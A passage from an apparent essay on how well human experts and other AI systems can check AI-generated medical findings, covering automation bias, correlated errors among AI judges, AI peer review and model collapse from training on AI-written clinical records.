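The physicians' own choices helped hide the error. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw 16 of them recover. About five of the seven or so untreated patients also recovered. The recovery rates were about the same, but 16 successes with the drug made a stronger impression than five without it. A trial avoids this problem by fixing the size of the comparison group in advance.

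The experiments don't show how much of the error came from the AI, because every physician saw the labels and people often come to believe in useless treatments when most patients recover anyway. The difference between the two groups shows that the labels mattered, but labels from a laboratory test might have had the same effect. The physicians had no medical knowledge to fall back on, and nobody told them whether the AI system had been tested. Vinas and colleagues accept that relying on it may have been partly reasonable, but that hardly explains why the physicians thought a useless drug worked after seeing 60 results.

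In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested the effect on more realistic cases, asking 27 radiologists to assess mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Experience gave some protection against wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced radiologists were right only 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right. For the least experienced, the figures were 20% and 80%.

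Training experts to use AI hasn't solved the problem either. Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan in 2025 in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Those given only correct advice averaged 85%, and those given wrong advice in three of the cases averaged 73%.

Doctors can also trust AI too little. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to judge how likely patients in written cases were to have a urinary infection. The physicians then saw a test result and could revise their estimates. Some were told the result came from an AI system and others that it came from an ordinary dipstick test, though both were equally accurate. Physicians revised their estimates 41% less when told the result came from AI, and about a third largely ignored the AI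 result.

The Danish doctors could compare the AI with a familiar test, while the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had nothing else to rely on. This may explain why the two groups made opposite mistakes. Neither group's trust matched the AI's accuracy, so telling doctors to be more sceptical of AI would improve some doctors' judgements and make others' worse.

### Doctors, AI and both together

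If human checking helps, doctors working with an AI should do better than the AI alone. Selin Everett and colleagues tested this in a 2025 trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, in which 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases. Clinicians who used ordinary reference sources scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. The AI alone scored 90%, but the difference between its score and those of the two groups that used it was not statistically significant.

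Ethan Goh's group at Stanford found much the same for decisions about what to do next for a patient. In its 2025 trial with 92 physicians, those who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who didn't, but about the same as GPT-4 alone. The physicians who used GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

Both trials show that AI helped the doctors, but neither shows that the doctors improved the AI's performance. But written cases leave out much of what a doctor contributes, because someone has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and written down the findings that matter. On a ward, the doctor might notice that the patient is confused about which pills they take, and someone would have to give the AI that information.

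OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, is a set of 5,000 health conversations. A group of 262 physicians wrote the criteria for a good answer to each conversation, and an AI model used these to score the answers. To test whether physicians could improve on AI, OpenAI gave them its models' answers and asked them to write better ones. The physicians improved on the answers of models from late summer 2024, but not on those of models from April 2025.

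The scoring may have put the physicians at a disadvantage. An answer gains points for each criterion it meets, which favours long, thorough replies, and doctors rarely write to patients that way. A doctor might also improve an answer by cutting it, which this scoring would not always reward. Still, the physicians had the same disadvantage with the older models and improved on those. OpenAI's models have improved considerably since then, so the same exercise would probably be harder for physicians now.

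### What makes a human check worthwhile

These results have a simple arithmetical explanation. Suppose an AI system is right in a share *q* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors, but also replaces a share *h* of its right answers with wrong ones. The review improves the results only if

(1 − *q*)*c* > *qh*

The left side is the share of cases the reviewer fixes, and the right side is the share the reviewer spoils by changing a right answer to a wrong one. As the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. The next table shows how many right answers a reviewer can spoil before the review does more harm than good, assuming the reviewer corrects half the errors.

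| AI's accuracy | Right answers the reviewer can afford to spoil |
|---|---|
| 58% (Kosmos's interpretations) | 36% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% (the AI alone in Everett's trial) | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.6% |

Physicians could therefore improve the 2024 answers in HealthBench but not the 2025 ones without having become worse at the task. This also means experts should spend their time where AI is often wrong. In a Kosmos report, they should check the interpretations before the data analyses.

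A reviewer can correct more errors by knowing things the AI doesn't. Mestre had unpublished work on the enzymes in Anthropic's announcement, and John Pak knew his own laboratory's equipment. A reviewer may also notice different things in the same text. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared AI models with experts at assessing papers on microbes that may cause cancer. GPT-5 models gave the papers scores close to the experts', but missed contradictions and methodological problems that the experts found. An expert who compared only the final scores would have seen little reason to step in.

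A well-calibrated reviewer changes fewer of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, because they overrule it only when they have good reason to. The experts in SciPredict seem to have been well calibrated, but doctors can't assume that they are too. People usually learn calibration from quick feedback, which weather forecasters get but specialists who choose drug targets don't.

Reviewers also need enough time to examine the evidence, not just judge whether a recommendation sounds reasonable. An explanation from the AI may not help much, since it can make a wrong recommendation more convincing as well as a right one. Information about the system's record may be more useful. Vinas and colleagues think their physicians would probably have paid more attention to the patients' recoveries if the AI system had been labelled as experimental. Showing the recovery rates with and without the drug side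 by side might also have helped.

Finally, a reviewer can write down a judgement before seeing the AI's. Ujué Agudo and colleagues tested this in 2024 with people who judged defendants in invented criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before judging for themselves. In Everett's trial the order made no significant difference, but the AI was right 90% of the time, so people had few chances to be misled. Judging first probably matters most for less reliable outputs, such as new explanations of a disease.

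If the reviewer judges first and somebody later tests the cases, the results also show how often the reviewer and the AI were each right when they disagreed. For drug candidates, this requires testing some that the reviewer would have rejected, such as a few of the 25 leukaemia hypotheses that the oncologists set aside.

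## Whether AI systems can check AI findings

Expert reviewers are slow and expensive, so one alternative is to have one AI system check another. A machine can look up every paper that a report cites and rerun every analysis, while an expert can do only a few in an afternoon. The machine costs cents to run, doesn't get bored, and usually gives the same verdict when run twice.

The best evidence for machine checking comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers gather every study on a medical question and combine the results. This involves picking out the relevant studies from thousands of search results and copying the data from each one. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compared a system called otto-SR with human researchers. The system found 96.7% of the relevant studies and the researchers found 81.7%, while both correctly rejected about 98% of the irrelevant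 ones. The system also extracted data more accurately (93.1% versus 79.7%). According to the paper's conference abstract, otto-SR redid and updated 12 published reviews in two days, working through 146,276 search results.

Other systems have done less well. *What level of automation is “good enough”?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) tested language models on extracting data for meta-analyses. The data they extracted was mostly right, but they left out a lot of key information. Instructions tailored to the task recovered some of it. Even a perfect extraction only reproduces what a paper reports, so if the researchers ran the trial badly, the review will include their flawed results.

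### How machines check

The simplest method is to have a second model criticise an answer and the first model rewrite it. Elicit's *BioDecisionBench* describes a research agent that works this way. Elicit gives the critic written guidance on common mistakes in drug development, such as mistaking correlation for causation. One test question was about studies in which cancer patients who received immunotherapy earlier in the day lived longer. Researchers had planned at least 13 randomised trials of the idea. The agent pointed out that the effect disappeared when the cut-off for "early" was moved from 3:48 pm to 3:18 pm. It also pointed out that patients who lived near the hospital got earlier appointments and had easier access to every kind of care.

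Elicit's agent scored 76.6% on 40 such tasks, and the better of two leading general models scored 68.7%. In preliminary tests, the agent had no lead without the critic. However, Elicit sells the agent and designed the test. Three AI models also marked the answers, so the result partly depends on the assumption that AI can check AI.

Another method is voting, in which several models answer the same question and a program picks the majority answer. If nine models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time.

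A checker can also run code instead of relying on a model's reading. If a paper reports that 37% of 20 patients improved, a short program can show that this is impossible, because seven patients would be 35% and eight would be 40%. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the roughly 45 numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by reading alone, and 91% when it could also run code and look things up. With so few errors, part of the gap may be chance. Rerunning an analysis can check whether the numbers follow from the data, but not whether the data are right or whether the conclusion follows from the numbers. Kosmos drew a conclusion about the cooled mice that didn't follow from its numbers.

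A system can trace an answer's claims to their sources by splitting the answer into single statements and looking for evidence on each. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* for 160 questions about European heart guidelines. One model answers a question from memory. For each claim in the answer, a search finds the five most relevant guideline passages, and a second model decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or leave it open. The first model then rewrites any contradicted claims, and the check repeats for up to three rounds.

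Only about half of the claims the checker flagged were wrong, but the system rewrites every flagged claim. Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 real errors that the checker still flagged in the final answers.

Co-Scientist's simulated debates are also a kind of check. In each debate, the system compares the strengths and weaknesses of two hypotheses and picks a winner. The winner's Elo rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was an upset. Under the standard Elo formula, a hypothesis with a 200-point lead over another should win about 76% of their debates. Debate may expose a weak argument that a single reading would miss. But the same underlying model generates the arguments for both sides and judges the result, so if it is wrong about some aspect of liver disease, hypotheses that fit the error will tend to win.

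### Why mathematics is easier

Mathematicians can avoid this problem by using a proof checker such as Lean. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language that spells out every step. A small program then tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps under fixed rules. The program isn't trained on textbooks, so it can't reproduce their mistakes, and it rejects a faulty proof even if the proof is persuasive. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but they can do that without following the proof, which might be thousands of lines long.

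A drug's effect on a patient depends on facts about the body that researchers have to measure, and they don't yet know many of them, so nobody can check a drug by proof from axioms. A program could prove that a dose calculation is correct, or that a trial's statistics follow from its data, but no amount of computing power would let it prove that binimetinib will help people with newly diagnosed leukaemia.

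Google DeepMind built a system called Aletheia, in which one part writes a mathematical proof in ordinary language and another looks for flaws and returns the proof for revision. In February 2026 it solved six of ten unpublished research problems within a week. This is encouraging for AI checking without a formal language. However, mathematicians could still settle whether each proof was right by reading it, which doctors can't do for a new drug target.

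### Errors that both systems share

Suppose 20% of an AI system's statements are wrong, and a second system checking them misses a tenth of the errors. If the two systems make mistakes independently, 2% of the statements are errors that go undetected.

Now suppose that half of the errors come from blind spots the two systems share. The checker misses all of those errors, which make up 10% of the statements. It also misses a tenth of the other errors, which adds 1%. In total, 11% of the statements are wrong and undetected, more than five times as many as before.

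In general, let *e* be the share of statements that are wrong, *b* the share of the errors that come from common blind spots, and *m* the share of the other errors that the checker misses. Then

share wrong and undetected = *e* × [*b* + (1 − *b*)*m*]

The next table keeps *e* at 20% and *m* at 10%, and also shows the effect of adding a second checker that has the same blind spots but otherwise makes independent mistakes.

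| Errors from common blind spots (*b*) | Wrong and undetected after one checker | After two checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| 25% | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 11% | 10.1% |

If the checkers share no blind spots, the second removes nine-tenths of the errors the first leaves behind. If half the errors come from shared blind spots, the second removes fewer than one in ten of those left, and adding more checkers of the same kind could not bring the share of errors remaining below 10%.

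Nobody seems to have measured *b* for AI-generated medical findings, but researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes on other tasks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. The more accurate the two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. Better models make fewer errors, but another model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

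AI models also tend to make similar errors when they forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual correlation among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such correlations do to a vote. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

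*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2, and at that correlation even a huge panel would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have been unanimous and wrong.

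A majority vote among AI models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that more models chose.

These results may not carry over exactly to medicine. Some of the models are old, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, including for sentences on which people often disagreed, so some of the "errors" the models shared may have been reasonable readings. In a related test on medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models wrong answers to questions about the images without revealing which model had produced each answer. The models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their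 own. A company should therefore avoid having a model check its own work, though using another company's model would remove only some of the errors that both models miss.

### AI judges and Rwandan clinicians

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, July 2026) compared AI judges with doctors who knew the patients' circumstances. Community health workers in Rwanda had written questions asking for help with patients, and AI models and local clinicians had answered them. Six other Rwandan clinicians gave the answers to 524 questions scores from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm, and understanding of local conditions. Five AI models then scored the same answers.

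The clinicians cost $9.17 per answer. The most expensive AI judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, cost about 12 cents, or 75 times less. Of the single models, its scores were also the closest to the clinicians', but they matched on only four of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria and matched on two, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight and matched on one. The best combination of models matched on five, but Williams and colleagues had chosen its weights to fit these same clinicians' scores, so it would probably do worse elsewhere.

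A "match" meant only that a model's average score on a criterion was almost certainly within 0.2 points of the clinicians' average. A model could pass that test and still disagree with the clinicians about which answers were good. The AI judges' average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.22 with the clinicians, 0.53 with each other and 0.90 with themselves on a second run.

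The AI judges failed most clearly at detecting demographic bias, such as answers that treat patients differently because of their sex or ethnicity. They gave almost every answer a perfect score for this, while the clinicians found problems in some of them. Someone who saw only the AI scores would have concluded that the answers were unbiased. Combining the judges couldn't help, because they all missed the same kind of problem.

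The clinicians were also an imperfect standard. Their agreement with each other averaged only 0.32, and they strongly favoured answers from fellow clinicians, though some of those answers may have been better. Three of the AI judges had a different bias and gave much higher scores to longer answers.

Williams and colleagues contrast their results with HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria that OpenAI tested. In HealthBench, the AI judge only had to decide whether an answer met physicians' specific requirements for that conversation, such as naming a drug and its dose. To judge an answer's "potential for demographic bias", a model has to work out for itself what bias would look like in a Rwandan village. AI judges may therefore need experts to decide beforehand what a good answer contains, which is feasible for common questions but much harder for a new explanation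 of a disease.

Other medical studies have found similar results. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between AI judges and experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely between tasks. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), newer models generally agreed with specialists on which AI tool gave the best answers, but not on how the others ranked. The correlation with specialists' ratings was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about zero for a panel of models. AI graders can also miss errors that a doctor would notice at once. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found 14 exam answers that used nonexistent medical terms, and the AI graders usually took no marks off for them.

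### Reviewing scientific papers

AI does better as a reviewer of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge whether each of 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers was correct, important and well supported. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, and 14 were in the health sciences. The journals' own reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and three AI models wrote the rest.

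| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human but spent less time on trivial points. They could list at most five criticisms per paper while the humans had no limit, so the AI reviewers may have looked better partly because they had to leave out their weaker points. About a quarter of their criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made.

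However, three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the points that a human reviewer raised. They often picked out the same part of a paper as the human but found a different fault with it. One of their most common weaknesses was limited knowledge of a subfield's usual methods. Two AI reviewers also made the same criticism about six times as often as two humans did. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second human, although agreement isn't always a fault, since two good reviewers should both notice a serious flaw.

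This kind of study can't show which errors every reviewer missed, so researchers plant errors themselves. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors across ten psychology papers and ran 11 AI systems or settings on them. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents per paper. Together the systems caught 93, and all 11 missed the other seven. The chance of all 11 missing any given error would have been about 1 in 6,500 if they had missed errors independently and all the errors had been equally hard to find.

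All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measurements. Without it, readers can't tell whether the researchers measured many things and reported only those that worked. A medical trial can mislead in the same way by leaving out a disappointing result. A checker reading only the paper has to notice that something is missing, though comparing the paper with the trial's public registration could reveal some omissions.

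Pooling helped in Litvak's test because an error counted as caught if any one system reported it. A majority vote would have thrown away errors that only one or two systems noticed. But pooling also collects every false alarm. Litvak didn't count those, but GPT-5.5 produced 704 comments on the ten papers in one setting, and somebody would have to decide which to act on. Good design may make false alarms manageable. Zubeldia and colleagues found false-positive rates below 10% for most of their systems, although they relied mainly on AI models to decide which alarms were false.

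### When people check only a part

If machines can find possible errors cheaply but can't always tell which are real, one solution is to have AI screen everything and experts review the cases where AI systems disagree. For the heart-guideline system, Masimov and colleagues had a second, stronger model re-examine 300 claims that the checker had accepted, and it disputed 11. An internist then judged those 11 and a random 89 of the others, without knowing what either model had decided. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong, and so were two of the 89 undisputed ones.

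At those rates, 10,000 accepted claims would include about 367 disputed ones, of which 100 would be wrong. An expert who read only the disputed claims would find those 100 errors, compared with about 12 from reading 367 claims at random, so disagreement between models is a very efficient way to choose which claims to check. But the expert would miss about 216 other errors, roughly two-thirds of the total, among the undisputed claims. These estimates rest on only five errors, so they could be far off.

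Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but that figure counts only errors in claims the checker was still flagging. From the internist's sample, they estimate that about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. The checker had correctly flagged 284 wrong claims, so it may well have missed more errors than it caught, which nobody could have known without reviewing claims it had passed.

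A sensible division of labour would therefore give experts the disputed cases and a random sample of the undisputed ones. They would correct errors in the disputed cases and use the sample to estimate how many errors remain in the rest. That estimate is reliable only if several conditions hold.

The experts must be able to find the right answer. An internist could compare a claim with established medical knowledge, but a sample of new drug targets would have to be tested in a laboratory. The experts should also judge each case before seeing the AI's verdict, or automation bias could make the AI look more accurate than it is.

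Experts must also recognise most of the errors they see. If an error affects 5% of findings, a sample of 60 will usually reveal it, provided the expert always spots it. An expert who spots it only half the time needs a sample of about 120. An expert who has the same blind spot as the AI will never notice it, however large the sample.

Checking a sample is an adequate safeguard only if errors are common enough for the sample to catch or mild enough to tolerate. If an expert examines 300 findings and finds nothing wrong, up to 1% of the rest could still be wrong, which would mean 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 findings. That many might be tolerable in search results for a systematic review, since most would only mean some extra reading, but in prescriptions they could cause many deaths.

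An overall sample may also give little information about a small group. Suppose that 5% of a system's answers are in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, and that a tenth of those are wrong. A random sample of 300 answers would contain about 15 in Kinyarwanda, and there is a 21% chance that all 15 would be right. Most of the AI judges that Williams and colleagues tested did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English, so a group like this needs its own sample.

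Finally, the system must stay the same, because a sample from one model shows little about its successor, which may make different errors. A hospital whose supplier updates the model every two months would need six new samples a year, and experts with time to examine them.

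## What happens when medical AI learns from AI-generated material

A new model may also inherit errors from earlier models if its training data includes text they wrote. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* that nearly a third of American hospitals had brought generative AI into their clinical work by about 2024. The notes AI drafts stay in patients' records, and developers train later models on such records. This could cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy when each model learns from the output of the one before.

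### How rare conditions disappear

Suppose that a share *p* of patients have a certain condition, and a developer collects *n* records at random. Then

chance that no record mentions the condition = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a condition affects one person in 1,000, a set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no cases. A model trained only on a set with no cases can't restore the missing condition, and neither can a later model trained only on its output.

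Now suppose a model learns the 1,000 records perfectly and writes 1,000 new ones, with each condition as likely to appear as it was in the originals. A second model learns from the new set and writes another, and so on. Even with perfect models, a condition can drop out by chance in any round, after which it never returns. The table gives the approximate chance that it is missing from each set.

| Patients with the condition | First set (real) | Second set | Fifth set | Tenth set |
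|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 53% | 73% | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 4% | 18% |
| 1 in 20 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Conditions that survive appear at distorted rates. On average, the tenth set still contains one case of the one-in-1,000 condition. But 84% of the possible tenth sets contain none, so the others average about six cases each. A model trained on a set with six cases would learn a rate six times the true one.

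Real language models lose rare conditions faster, because the usual settings for generating text favour likely words. One setting, temperature, exaggerates the differences between likely and unlikely words when it is below 1. Suppose a model has learned that 1% of reports mention a fracture, and a single word determines whether each report it writes mentions one. At a temperature of 0.7, it would mention a fracture in about one report in 700. A second model trained on those reports and run at the same temperature would mention a fracture in about one in 12,000.

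Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which models lose rare cases, from late collapse, in which the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Besides the chance losses in the table, they describe two other sources of error. A model may be too simple to represent the data, and the training procedure may lead it to a wrong answer. Each new model is then trained on its predecessor's errors as if they were correct data.

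Researchers trained a small language model on a collection of Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on text the previous one had written. Later versions became worse at predicting the real articles. When they included 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

### Keeping the real data

Much of the damage in such experiments comes from throwing the real data away. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data in each round with adding the new data to everything collected before. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they could calculate the result exactly. Let *E* be the error of the first model, which learns only from real data. After *n* rounds,

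error if generated data replace the old = *E* × *n*

error if generated data join the old = *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is ten times *E* if the developer replaces the data each round, but only 1.55 times *E* if they keep it all. In the tenth round, the newest data make up a tenth of the training set, so their random errors shift the model a tenth as far as they would if the model trained on them alone. Because the formulas measure squared error, the tenth round adds only a hundredth of *E*.

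Experiments with small language models that wrote children's stories gave a similar result. The error rose from round to round only when the researchers replaced the data instead of keeping it. In an experiment with pictures of faces, however, the error rose slowly even though the real pictures stayed in the training set, and the later models stopped drawing details such as glasses. A small tumour on a chest X-ray is a similarly minor visual detail, but losing it matters much more than losing a pair of glasses.

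Researchers still disagree about whether keeping the data prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that it only delays collapse. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in the essay *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. In one case, two teams discussed the same chart, in which the error doubled and then levelled off. The first team called this collapse because the error had risen, and the second said the models had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising, though the doubling would matter more to a patient.

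Schaeffer, who also worked on the study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, argues in a paper with other researchers that the most alarming forecasts assume developers will delete all their earlier data, which they have no reason to do. But he and his co-authors regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat. A milder harm is also possible, in which a model does not get worse but stops improving as more data of the same mixture are added to its training set. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that this can happen even if generated data make up as little as 0.1% of the set.

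Keeping old human-written records protects only the knowledge in them. If a new infection appears in 2028 and AI drafts most of the notes about it from the first week, there will be no older human-written notes about it to keep. The same is true of a new drug's side effects.

### Four generations of medical records

The most thorough medical experiment, by He and colleagues, was published in January 2026. They trained a first model, generation 0, on real data and had it write a new training set. Generation 1 learned only from that set, generation 2 only from generation 1's output, and so on to generation 4. Each generation began with a fresh copy of the same starting model, so any decline came from the data, not accumulated training.

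They repeated this with several kinds of material. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, generated X-ray reports and clinical notes. R2GenGPT generated reports from chest X-rays, and an image generator produced synthetic X-rays.

| Material | Measure | At the start | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216,307 chest X-ray reports | Different words used | 12,078 | about 200 |
| 790 clinical notes | Different medical terms used | 656 | 222 |
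| 9,781 X-rays with reports | Reports unlike any other | 96.2% | 0.9% |
| 9,781 X-rays with reports | Critical findings detected | 80% | 8% |
| 5,534 chest X-ray images | Images that appear to show men | 53% | 70% |

By generation 4, the sampled X-ray reports from GPT-2 no longer mentioned masses, nodules or fractures. In a separate test, a larger version of GPT-2 wrote instructions for patients leaving hospital. Useful advice in these instructions, such as when to take a medicine or which symptoms need urgent care, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 items per 1,000 words.

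The R2GenGPT experiment is the most worrying because the system was given the same real X-rays in every generation, and only the training reports were AI-generated. Reports of "no acute findings" when the X-ray showed a dangerous abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The 40.3% may understate the failure because it is probably a share of all reports, including those on patients with nothing wrong. Generation 4 labeled 95% of the X-rays normal and detected only 8% of critical findings, so it must have missed nearly everyone who was seriously ill.

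The language models also became more confident as they got worse. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each point, so a lower score means more confidence. In one run, generation 4 had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own reports and 211.5 on real ones. A developer who tested it only on text like its training data would have seen a nearly perfect score.

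Finally, two physicians edited 100 hospital discharge summaries until each was fit to use. The summaries covered 25 patients, with one version from each of four generations, and the physicians didn't know which generation each version came from. The numbering differs here because generation 1 was trained on real summaries.

| Generation | Learned from | Text the physicians changed | AI text they kept |
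|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real summaries | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| 2 | Generation 1's output | 65.4% | 47.7% |
| 3 and 4 | The previous generation's output | 87.6% on average | under 22% |

### How far the results apply

The main runs used only generated data, which nobody corrected between rounds. To reproduce this, a hospital would have to discard all its human-written records and train several models in a row on unedited AI text. As He and colleagues acknowledge, contamination may happen more gradually in practice than in their "controlled, accelerated" set-up.

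Most of the models were also small or old. The newest language model, Qwen3-8B, learned from records of glaucoma patients. Unlike GPT-2's, its vocabulary grew, from 11,195 words to 37,456, because it picked up irrelevant words. Terms for the types of glaucoma still fell by 78.5%, so the model's larger size did not prevent the loss. But it had only 800 records to learn from, and a current model with far more data might lose much less.

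The researchers gave the GPT-2 report generator no patient information, only the word "Findings:", and let it continue at a temperature of 0.7 with the least likely words excluded. Those settings made rare findings almost certain to disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues likewise found that error grew faster at a lower temperature. The result is still relevant because such settings are common, but every hospital note starts with a real patient, and some patients have rare diseases. R2GenGPT was given real X-rays and still failed, which suggests that real patients are not enough if the descriptions attached to them are wrong.

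Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The overall safety score fell from 0.843 to 0.381, a drop of 55%, but the text also gives the drop as 70%. The share of X-rays that the first R2GenGPT model called normal appears as both 60% and 40.1%. Generation 4 supposedly reported a collapsed lung in 95% of X-rays while calling 95% of them normal. The collapsed-lung count may have included reports that said "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung). These inconsistencies don't reverse the overall pattern, which is the same across several kinds of data, but they make the exact percentages hard to trust.

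According to the abstract, AI-written documents become "clinically useless after just two generations", but the physicians kept 47.7% of the text from generation 2. The claim fits better if "two generations" means two rounds of training on generated data, which lead to generation 3, where the physicians kept less than 22%. Even then, the comparison starts from a weak system, since the physicians had to change more than half of the text from the model trained only on real summaries.

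The study also concludes that fluent but unsafe text would get past doctors in practice. Automation bias makes this plausible, especially when doctors are busy. But in the same test, the two physicians had to edit every summary, and they rewrote nearly 90% of the worst ones. If doctors did that before saving a note, the next model would learn mostly from the doctors' words. The danger therefore depends on how carefully doctors edit drafts at work, which the experiment didn't measure.

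### What slowed the decline

He and colleagues tried three remedies: mixing in real data, generating more data, and filtering. For text, they trained GPT-2 on X-ray reports for four rounds and measured its perplexity on real reports, which started at about 5.4.

| Training set in each round | Perplexity on real reports after four rounds |
|---|---|
| 5,000 generated reports | 211.5 |
| Generated reports only, increasing to 25,000 | 346.6 |
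| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

More generated data made the results worse. Real data helped a great deal, and the first 25% brought most of the benefit. However, real data did much more to preserve how well the model handled real reports than to preserve the variety of the reports it wrote. With 25% real data, its output contained only 43 different words, compared with 6,025 at the start and 62 with no real data. Filtering raised the 43 to 93, still far too few to describe what radiologists see.

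Filtering was more useful for generated X-ray images. Using 25% real images with filtering gave nearly the same quality as using 50% without it. The best mixture depended on the measure. Using 75% real images improved the spread of patients' ages the most, while 50% came closest to the original balance of men and women.

Studies also disagree about how much real data is enough. Shumailov and colleagues saw only slight harm with 10% real data. But *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that errors kept building up in an image-generating model when 10% of each training set was fresh real data. A review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), cites a proof that the share of real data must stay high enough, but it gives no single figure that suits every model. A hospital would have to find its own threshold by testing on real records,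 with separate tests for rare conditions.

No doctor took part in the filtering. For text, the researchers used a larger version of GPT-2 to measure how closely each generated report resembled real ones, and kept the closest three-quarters. Among the real reports, they favoured the most unusual to preserve rare cases. In the abstract, they nevertheless warn of disaster "without policy-mandated human oversight". The experiments support keeping real data much more directly than they support expert review, which the researchers never tested as a remedy.

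Hospitals can keep real data separate from AI-generated data only if they record where everything they store came from. He et al. want permanent labels on AI-generated text in patients' records, a minimum share of human-written data whenever developers retrain a model, and a clinician's signature on any AI-written document that goes to a patient. In the editorial *Is medical science the tipping point of AI?*, Saikia (2025) makes a similar proposal for the medical literature. Developers would separate it into original measurements and trial reports, human commentary, and AI-written text.

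Neither "human" nor "AI" accurately labels a note when a doctor has changed 57% of an AI draft. Software could instead store both the draft and the final version, which would show what the doctor changed. Those corrections might be the hospital's most valuable training data, because they show where the AI was wrong. Storing drafts from now on would also be much easier than working out years later who wrote each sentence.

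### What expert checking could add

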